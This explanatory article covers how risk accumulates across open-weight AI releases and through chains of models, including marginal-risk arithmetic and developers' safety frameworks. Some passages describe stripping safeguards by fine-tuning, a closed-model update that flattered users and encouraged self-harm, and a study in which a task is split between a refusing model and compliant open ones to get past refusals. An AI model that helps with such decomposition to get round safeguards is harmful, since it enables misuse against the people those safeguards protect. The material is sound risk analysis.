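# Cumulative and chained risk from interacting open-weight models: why system-wide risk is hard to measure

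## Open-weight models and the ways they are combined

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People retrain such a model, merge it with others, connect it to software tools and feed its output to other models. Developers and government institutes mostly test models one at a time, but a set of models can carry risks that none of them carries alone. Cumulative risk is the total risk after many releases, counted from a fixed starting point. Chained risk arises when one model's output becomes another's input and the sequence is more dangerous than any of its models alone. Both are part of system-level risk, which covers the models, their users and the surrounding defences together.

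### Weights, downloads and services

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, arranges the ways of sharing a model along a scale. At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. Further along, customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. With open weights, customers get a copy of the weights. Few of these releases are "open source" in the strict sense, because developers usually keep the training data and code private. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey, and none came with the data recipe that the Open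 Source Initiative's definition requires, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Someone who can download an open-weight model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Many people therefore use open models through a hosting company, much as they would a closed one. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to hundreds of models, eight of the top ten by volume in August 2026 were open-weight. A host can filter and monitor traffic, but a user who dislikes this can switch hosts or, with enough hardware, run the model themselves.

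Organisations also mix open and closed models. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, 73 percent of large enterprises have adopted closed models and 57 percent use open ones. If both shares refer to the same firms, at least 30 percent use both. An actor's model pool is the set of models it can use at a given date, and for many actors the pool evidently includes both kinds.

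### Fine-tuning, safeguards and agents

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to adapt it to legal drafting or to a language the developer neglected. The result is called a derivative, as are models made by merging or compressing released ones.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside the model, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and bans. Open release weakens both kinds. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch off the outer filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. They count thousands of open-weight text models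 fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safety training as a side effect, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a developer of open-weight models.

The most durable safeguard at present seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data before a planned release of the weights. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody outside the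 company has verified the result, and the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Data filtering may also protect less when models are combined, because a second model could supply hazardous information while the filtered model is running, and Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use information supplied this way.

An AI agent is a model inside software that lets it take many steps towards a goal with little human direction, for example by running programs or searching the web. Agents make more combinations possible because one agent can use other models, or communicate with other agents, without a person passing the messages.

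### What a single-model evaluation consists of

A single-model evaluation tests what one model can or will do without other models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a fairly thorough one in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its testers gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, at four levels of difficulty from technical novice to expert. They allowed five attempts per task and capped how much text the model could process. They then ran models as agents in simulated networks. One network represents a company with about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps from first access to the end of the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The score is the average number of steps completed over ten runs.

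AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than well-defended real networks. But its testers did not tune their set-up to each open model, so they probably slightly underestimated what the models can do.

Other evaluations apply the same design to different subjects. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in mathematics, software engineering and science as well as cyber skills, and judged it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, though well short of the strongest closed US models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot's announced date for publishing its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit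 for a vulnerability it is given. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That score doesn't show how far Kimi K3 would get if a stronger model helped with the parts where it fails.

A developer of an open-weight model has reason to test more than the version it publishes. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating what a capable attacker could extract by tampering with the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did something like this for its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions stayed below its high capability thresholds. This kind of testing covers many variants of a model but examines only one model at a time.

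### Why a release is final

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate why releasing an open-weight model is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version for every user. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading over 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face. Removing a model from a platform deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and people can upload them elsewhere. Corrections may not reach every copy either, because each downstream developer decides whether to install them.

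A developer that offers a model through an API can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded copy sends no data back to the developer, so the developer cannot observe what the copy does or which other models it works with. This makes the risk harder to measure as well as to control.

Some developers delay publishing the weights for this reason. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. A staged release gives developers time to find problems, but only until the weights are published.

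### The distance between open and closed models

How much an open release adds to the pool depends partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lag by an average of four months in general capability, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to exceed the closed model's. The gap averaged 8 index points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

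Epoch AI thinks this may understate the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that private tests may exaggerate it when a hosting provider runs a degraded copy of an open model.

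In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks and a closed model from the previous November in the simulated networks. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that its figures cover only cyber capabilities and do not support inferences about others. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher estimate does not establish that the gap has widened.

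AISI is interested in the gap because it approximates how long defenders have before today's best closed capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The gap is less informative about combinations of models, because it compares the best single open model with the best single closed one, and an actor may be able to use both.

### What openness is good for

With open weights, a hospital or ministry can run a model on its own machines, where its data stays and no provider can alter or withdraw the model. Researchers and firms with small budgets can build on systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Independent testers can also use them to check a developer's claims or to attack the model with the same tools an adversary would have.

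Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in in July 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as ransomware crews do. Some evidence supports the point about speed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Whether defenders or attackers gain more from a given release probably depends on how fast the people at risk can update.

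### Model, deployed system, ecosystem

Two of the things an assessor can examine are the model and the deployed system. The model is the weights and the program that runs them. The deployed system is one or more models and everything around them in actual use, such as a bank's customer chatbot with its filters, instructions and access to account records. The same weights running on a private computer without the filters are a different deployed system with a different risk. The developer of a closed model can test the system roughly as customers will use it. An open-weight developer cannot know what systems others will build, so Tse and colleagues propose that it assess the most that anyone could get the weights to do.

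The ecosystem is the whole population of models in circulation, together with their derivatives, hosts and users and society's defences. System-level risk is a property of this ecosystem rather than of any one deployed system. Testing the original model would miss much of what happens in the ecosystem. For instance, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without that skill can then download. According to the same source, whether a release is acceptable can also depend on how well prepared society is for it.

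### Four routes to joint risk

Models can produce risk jointly by four routes.

- Successive releases: each new model adds a little to what people could already do, and the additions pile up. If one household paves its front garden the street drains as before, but if forty do, it floods.
- Chains: one model does the part of a task that another cannot, and between them they finish it. A mechanic who reads no German and a German speaker who has never held a spanner can together repair a boiler from its German manual.
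- Shared components: many models or products contain the same part, so a single flaw makes them fail together. Several makes of car with the same airbag go back to the garage in the same recall.
- Simultaneous interaction: many models act at once and affect one another, with a result that none of them would produce alone. Navigation apps send thousands of drivers down the same quiet lane to avoid a traffic jam, and the lane jams.

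The routes have to be assessed differently. A chain requires someone who can use several models and divide the work between them. Successive releases can raise the total risk even if each user uses only one model. Bengio and colleagues warn that this total can become substantial even though each release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models and technologies, looks acceptable. Shared components can create risk even if nobody intends harm.

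Open release also contributes more to some risks than to others. Tse and colleagues accept that flaws in a few widely used open base models can cause correlated failures, in which many products go wrong on the same cases. They leave broader systemic risks out of their framework because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes these worse than closed release does. One of the two organisations behind the framework sells open models, which may be a reason to give that judgement somewhat less weight, but agents built on closed models can clearly interact in large numbers too.

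## Marginal risk and how small increases add up

Of the four routes to joint risk, successive releases are the simplest, because the models never have to work together. They are also easy to miss, since assessors usually judge an open release by what that release adds. Let S be the model pool before a release, m the new model, and R(S) the risk with that pool, for instance the probability that someone causes a particular kind of disaster within a year. The marginal risk of m is then

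R(S with m) − R(S).

If the yearly probability is 1 percent without the model (the baseline, R(S)) and 1.08 percent with it, the marginal risk is 0.08 percentage points. A very dangerous model can have a marginal risk close to zero if the pool already contains one that is equally dangerous and equally easy to use. Marginal risk can also be negative if the new model helps defenders more than attackers.

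### Where the idea came from

Marginal risk entered the debate on open models mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, although several of the same people had already recommended the idea in a policy brief. The 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release. They complained that warnings about open models often showed only that a model could produce something dangerous. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, for example, but so can the internet. Their framework for analysing misuse has six steps:

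1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition, allowing for new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. As a result, none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though Kapoor and colleagues noted that this did not make the studies wrong.

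They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the result, and many such models ran on a phone.

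An assessor revisiting the first verdict today would have to start from different evidence. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. Since then, an open model has produced the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI reported, although this was in a researchers' test, not a crime. The verdict also rested on stated assumptions, including that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

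The approach gained support partly because it is practical. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that absolute risk is hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. A comparison can still be meaningful when both absolute figures are uncertain. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system but have no reliable record of how often either errs. Regulators had also used the idea before, in a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

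It also answered a fair complaint from people who publish open models that critics blamed them for dangers that would exist anyway. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarised the six steps within months of their publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one approach to judging open releases, and its references for the idea include a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

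### A baseline that moves

Steps 2 and 3 of the original framework describe a world without open models. Kapoor and colleagues also allowed other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Later users of the framework, including Bengio and colleagues, have often used the world on the day of release as the baseline, with all earlier open models in it. The two baselines are the same for the first open model but may differ greatly by the tenth.

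The argument that small increases accumulate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assessors compare each release with the world just before it.
2. They find each increase acceptable, so the release goes ahead.
3. The released model joins the pool, and the next comparison starts from the new level.
4. So each decision covers one step, and no decision examines the total.

The arithmetic is simple. Call the starting pool S₀, the pool after one release S₁, and so on up to Sₙ. Adding up all the marginal risks gives

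[R(S₁) − R(S₀)] + [R(S₂) − R(S₁)] + … + [R(Sₙ) − R(Sₙ₋₁)] = R(Sₙ) − R(S₀).

The middle terms cancel, leaving the whole rise since the start. Even if a rule limits each bracket to a small amount ε, the total can rise by n times ε, and n has no limit. This can happen even if every assessment is accurate and honest. When models complement each other, the order of release affects how much of the rise each one accounts for, but the sum stays the same.

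Open weights make the third premise especially firm, because a published model never leaves the pool.

Bengio and colleagues cite two works for their warning that small increases "can compound over time into substantial increases in total risk". One is *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), a workshop paper by Alaga and Chen. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, probably the same paper under another title, contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It warns that switching to the second baseline could make every model look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The other work, Ajuzieogu's *The Term Structure of AI Risk* (2025), is about economic frameworks for pricing long-term uncertainty over AI.

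Alaga and Chen review developers' policies and reason about where those policies could lead. They do not measure a rise in risk, so their paper supports only the claim that risk can accumulate, which the arithmetic already shows. Determining whether risk is accumulating, and how fast, requires other evidence.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It singles out open-weight developers who compare a new release with their own previous one. Risk would grow exponentially if each release raised it by a similar percentage, but only linearly if each added a similar amount. Nobody seems to have data that would distinguish these two cases.

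### Ten releases under a 10 percent rule

Suppose the yearly probability of some disaster is 1 percent, and a developer may publish a model if it raises the current probability by no more than a tenth of its current value. Ten developers could then publish models in turn, each raising the probability by 8 percent of its current value, and every release would be allowed.

| Releases so far | Yearly probability | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the starting level |
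|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.08% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.17% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.47% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 2.16% | 8% | 116% |

After the tenth release the probability is 1 percent × 1.08¹⁰, or 2.16 percent. An event expected about once a century is now expected about once every 46 years. If the rule had used the starting level as a fixed baseline, the limit would have been 1.1 percent and the second release would have exceeded it. Ten releases is a plausible number, since Mozilla's survey of September 2026 counted 16 notable ones.

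Another flaw in a percentage rule is that the permitted increase grows with the risk. In the example, the first release adds 0.08 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.16. A fixed limit of 0.1 points per release would slow the accumulation but not end it. It would have stopped the fourth release, but ten releases that each added 0.09 points would all have passed and brought the total to 1.9 percent.

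The numbers are invented, and no existing evaluation could reliably distinguish a yearly probability of 1 percent from one of 1.08 percent. In practice, each of the ten assessors might report finding no increase, and each would be describing the evidence honestly.

### How well the premises hold

The example assumes that every release adds some risk, that nobody improves the defences and that no model ever drops out of use. All three assumptions can be disputed.

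Many releases duplicate existing capabilities. Tse and colleagues note that an open model adds very little risk if it only replicates capabilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. If five of the ten models in the example were duplicates, the probability would end at 1.47 percent instead of 2.16 percent. The rise would be much smaller but would still break the fixed 10 percent limit. An open model that matches a closed one does not count as a duplicate here, because its users can remove the safeguards.

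A new model can add risk even if it only duplicates an existing model's capabilities. Williams and colleagues examine a related case, in which a company weakens its safeguards because an equally capable rival model has weaker ones. The misuse risk stays the same only if malicious users know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A famous model with good documentation may reach people who had never heard of an obscure earlier model with the same capabilities.

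Accidental harm grows roughly with the number of users. If a chatbot occasionally gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. The argument that a model adds little risk if it duplicates existing ones is therefore a poor one about ordinary users, though it is a good one about a skilled attacker who already has every model.

Defences also improve between releases, which can lower the baseline. In the example, defenders would have to cut the risk by about 7.4 percent after each release to cancel an 8 percent rise. If they managed 5 percent each time, the probability would reach 1.29 percent after ten releases. Under the fifth step of the original framework, assessors should anticipate such changes, and some of the improvement may come from the open models themselves. However, if the baseline falls because hospitals have patched their systems,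 a rule based only on the latest level of risk allows the next release to cancel the gain, leaving the hospitals no safer than before they spent money on patching.

Displacement is the weakest of the three objections when it comes to misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm can keep the old model. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about sexual images, saying that people will continue to misuse models already released even if future ones have robust safeguards. Accidents should become rarer if newer models have fewer faults, since most people do move to them. Displacement probably matters more for closed models, which companies regularly retire.

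The second premise may also become easier to satisfy as the total risk rises. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not excuse it. One commenter suggests that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing the disaster. Two of them bring the total to 96 percent, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points.

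The reply is arithmetically correct, but it makes the rule look worse. Under a test based only on added probability, the first developer would be intolerable and the third a minor concern, although all three are equally reckless. The effect is negligible at low probabilities, so it barely changes the ten-release example, but it matters for anyone who already believes that the total probability is high.

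The comparison with virus laboratories gives only limited support for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, because those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight and open-weight developers have nothing comparable. Williams and colleagues mention that people do sometimes use marginal risk in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may seem to add little risk.

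### One decision and a series of decisions

Defenders of marginal risk have a strong reply to these objections. They argue that a developer deciding whether to publish a model controls only that model, so the right quantity to consider is the difference in risk with and without the release. If the models already available make an attack easy, withholding one more doesn't prevent it, and the hospitals, researchers and small firms that would have used the model lose out. On this view, a developer who ignored marginal risk would give up those benefits for no gain in safety.

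That seems right for a single release, but a rule that is sensible for one release may not be sensible for a hundred. A fishing authority can accept that one more boat makes no measurable difference to the stock and still need a quota, because it is responsible for the whole catch. Kapoor and colleagues did not claim otherwise, and they wrote that their framework was not complete enough to decide whether a model should be released, because it offers no way to weigh added benefits against added risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

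Measuring how a series of small increases adds up requires a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without large language models. It breaks a scenario into parts, estimates each part from historical rates, case studies and expert advice, and then estimates what AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for attacks such as phishing, ransomware and espionage, and compares a world in which attackers gain no significant benefit from AI with one in which they all use it fully. This comparison measures the effect of the whole pool of models at once, which is necessary if small increases accumulate.

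A fixed baseline, however, becomes harder to estimate each year because the world without AI becomes more hypothetical. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model increases someone's chance of success, typically compare people who use a model with people who have only web search, but web search now often includes AI answers. A fixed baseline can also be unfair to later releases. In the example, the second release uses up the whole allowance, so a third model would fail even if it added no risk. The fixed baseline is therefore useful for judging whether total risk has become too high, and the marginal figure for judging how much a particular model contributes to it.

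Other industries use limits that do not depend on what competitors do. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation rules set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. These limits do not cap the total either, since more flying means more expected crashes, but anyone can multiply the aviation limit by the number of flight-hours to see what the total might be. The total cannot be calculated this way from a limit on marginal risk, which can also loosen when a competitor takes more risk.

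### Rivals' releases as a baseline

Some developers have written the moving baseline into their own rules. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred to competitors' models in judging risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

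OpenAI's clause is among the most detailed. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, and the top two are High and Critical. If another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger. In a May 2025 policy that it has since replaced, Anthropic gave itself similar permission on the ground that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

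OpenAI's conditions address the most obvious abuse, a race to the lowest standard, but would be difficult to meet. OpenAI would need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, which developers struggle to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection in 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed it. The clause also does little to stop small increases in risk from adding up. "Meaningfully" applies to one adjustment at a time, so if several companies each make a change too small to be meaningful, all of them comply. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, warned in 2025 that such uses of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep", as Williams and colleagues report.

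The other frameworks are less explicit. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Amazon's refers to uplift beyond "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Microsoft assesses its own models against a baseline that includes currently available open-weight models, so each open release permanently raises that baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this approach because it makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

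Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches its critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Suppose two models are each sufficient for the same attack. Neither is critical, because the attack could still happen using the other, even though withholding both would have prevented it. Williams and colleagues describe a parallel in liability law. A worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries hold all the operators liable.

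The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, leaves room for developers to assess either total risk or only the risk their model adds. Williams and colleagues read its Commitment 6, on security, as allowing developers to compare their models with open ones. This makes some sense, because protecting weights from theft achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. They find it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison when choosing safety measures, such as those that stop a model from assisting an attack. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the Code also requires signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk. Signatories could notice risk accumulating only if they set these thresholds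 for total risk rather than added risk.

There is also no common standard to prevent the least cautious developer from moving everyone's baseline. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for open-weight developers matches the effort of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed those models get the most intensive evaluation, and releases well below them get lighter measures. As closed models improve, a model of the same ability moves into a lighter category, even if the world is no better prepared for it. The framework partly addresses this problem by setting red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes. Developers should suspend a release that approaches one, regardless of what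 rivals have done. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that small increases can compound, and they advise developers to conduct their own periodic reviews of whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the appropriate threshold.

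## Chains of models that do together what none does alone

Successive releases can add up to a larger risk even if nobody uses two models on the same job. In a chain, someone combines models on one job, so a model that looks harmless in its own tests may add a great deal of risk if a model that complements it is already available.

### Defining chained risk

Take one task, one model pool M, and one actor with a certain amount of skill, time and money. Let s(M) be the highest success rate this actor could reach by any strategy that uses models from the pool, and s(m) the highest rate with model m and no other. There is chained risk on this task if

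s(M) > the largest s(m) of any model m in M,

and the difference between the two sides is its size. The left side can never be the smaller one, because the actor is free to ignore every model except the best. If the two sides are equal, the models are only substitutes. A second model is then a spare, useful if a provider closes the actor's account but no help with the task itself.

The definition holds the actor fixed so that gains from an extra week of work or a clever friend's help don't count as effects of the chain.

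However, nobody can observe the highest possible success rate. A test measures what one strategy achieved, so it gives only a lower bound, both for the pool and for each single model. Testers will overstate the chained risk if they try harder with the combination than with its members, and will understate it if they miss a good combination. Even a modest pool allows far more combinations than anyone can try.

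### A task with three steps

Suppose a task has three steps, all of which must succeed, and two models have these chances at each step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Better model at each step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

An assessor who tested the models separately would report success rates of about 8 and 5 percent. Someone who has both and knows when to use each succeeds 73 percent of the time, nine times the rate of model A alone.

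Multiplying the three numbers assumes independence, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is often false for real tasks, for instance because a case that is hard at one step is hard at the others too. The conclusion still holds without independence if each model keeps its average success rate at each step. The pair must then succeed in at least 70 percent of cases, because three steps that each fail in 10 percent of cases can cause failure in at most 30 percent. Alone, model A can succeed in at most 10 percent of cases and model B in at most 20 percent, however their failures overlap.

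The handover is more fragile. Model A's success rate of 0.9 at step 3 may hold only when it continues its own work. If it could not use model B's output, the actor would have to let B finish, and the pair's success rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.243. That is still three times A's rate alone, but well below the 0.729 with a working handover.

Easy retries also shrink the advantage of chaining. If the actor can check each step and attempt it up to ten times, with independent chances each time, model A completes the task 65 percent of the time, model B 87 percent, and the pair almost always. The chain now adds 13 percentage points over model B alone, and model B, which looked weaker on a single attempt, is now better than model A. Chaining therefore matters most where attempts take a lot of time or money, failures are hard to notice before the end, or a model fails at the same step every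 time, for example because it always refuses.

Single-model scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A third model that completed each step half the time would score 0.125 alone, the highest of the three, but would add nothing to a pool that already held A and B. Model B has the lowest score, yet adding it to a pool that held only A would raise the success rate from 8 to 73 percent. Its marginal risk is large because A is already in the pool. Testing each step separately would reveal this if the assessor had guessed the right steps.

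### A harmless chain: designing proteins

Biologists use a chain of models to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is useful for making drugs. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds into a shape. *De novo protein design*, a review of the field, describes a workflow in which a model called RFdiffusion generates the shape of the protein's backbone. ProteinMPNN then proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Finally, AlphaFold2 predicts the structure the sequence would take, so researchers can discard designs unlikely to work.

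Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, tested the chain on five targets, making 95 designs for each in the laboratory. Across all targets, 19 percent of the designs bound well enough to count as successes. That rate was roughly a hundred times higher than that of the group's earlier method, which had needed thousands of designs per target. They credit about a factor of ten to RFdiffusion and another factor of ten to filtering with AlphaFold2, so the gains from the two links multiplied, much as in the three-step example.

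*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, which added these tools to the older method, found that checking designs with AlphaFold2 or a similar model raised success nearly tenfold. In that study, ProteinMPNN seems to have mainly saved computing time, which can be reason enough to include a model in a chain.

In ordinary use, none of the three models could do the whole job. A later system, BindCraft, gets new designs out of AlphaFold, a model built for prediction, by adjusting a sequence until AlphaFold predicts that it will bind. According to *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025), designs made this way often did poorly in the laboratory, and BindCraft uses ProteinMPNN to rework them. The full pipeline averaged 49.5 percent success over ten targets, but this rate is not directly comparable with the one in the RFdiffusion study, which used a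 different set of targets. How much one model can do alone evidently depends on how inventive its users are, so the part of the definition about what no model does alone is hard to apply, even in a field that publishes its work openly.

### The founding experiment on misuse

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt shifted the question from useful chains of models to harmful ones in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which they circulated in 2024 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

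Their threat model works like a game. An adversary has a set of models and a yes-or-no test for whether an output is the harmful one it wants. At each turn it reviews the history so far, picks a model, writes a prompt and receives an output. It wins as soon as an output passes the test, and loses if none passes within a fixed number of turns. If the set contains only one model, or copies of one model, the game reduces to single-model misuse. The adversary gains from a larger set only when the models have complementary strengths.

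The adversary also has to be limited, because someone who could write the harmful output unaided could have a model copy it, and every model would look equally dangerous. Jones and colleagues mostly study automated misuse, in which a person fixes a strategy in advance and the models carry it out.

The main test had 300 coding cases, made from 100 programming questions with three variants each. A case counted as a success if the code worked and had the harmful property the adversary wanted. The closed models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, which almost always refused. The open models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two models from the French developer Mistral. Most of the open models nearly always complied but often lacked the skill to succeed.

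Each model had two controls. In one, the adversary asked a single model for the whole task at once. In the other, it split the task but gave every part to the same model. The second control was needed to tell whether the benefit came from using two models or only from splitting up the work.

| Open model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
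| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the closed models, never succeeded alone. People usually cite its result with Llama 2 70B, the most favourable pair, which succeeded 43 percent of the time when neither model exceeded about 3 percent alone. Mixtral gained 6 points from pairing, with an uncertainty of about 2.5 points on each of its solo and paired success rates, and it did slightly worse with the smallest Claude model than alone.

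Under the definition of chained risk, the same table shows a serious effect, but one much smaller than a rise from 3 to 43 percent. An actor who can download Llama 2 70B can also download Mixtral. Among all eight models, the best single one succeeded in 25.3 percent of cases and the best pair in 49.7 percent, so chaining roughly doubled the success rate for someone with access to all of them.

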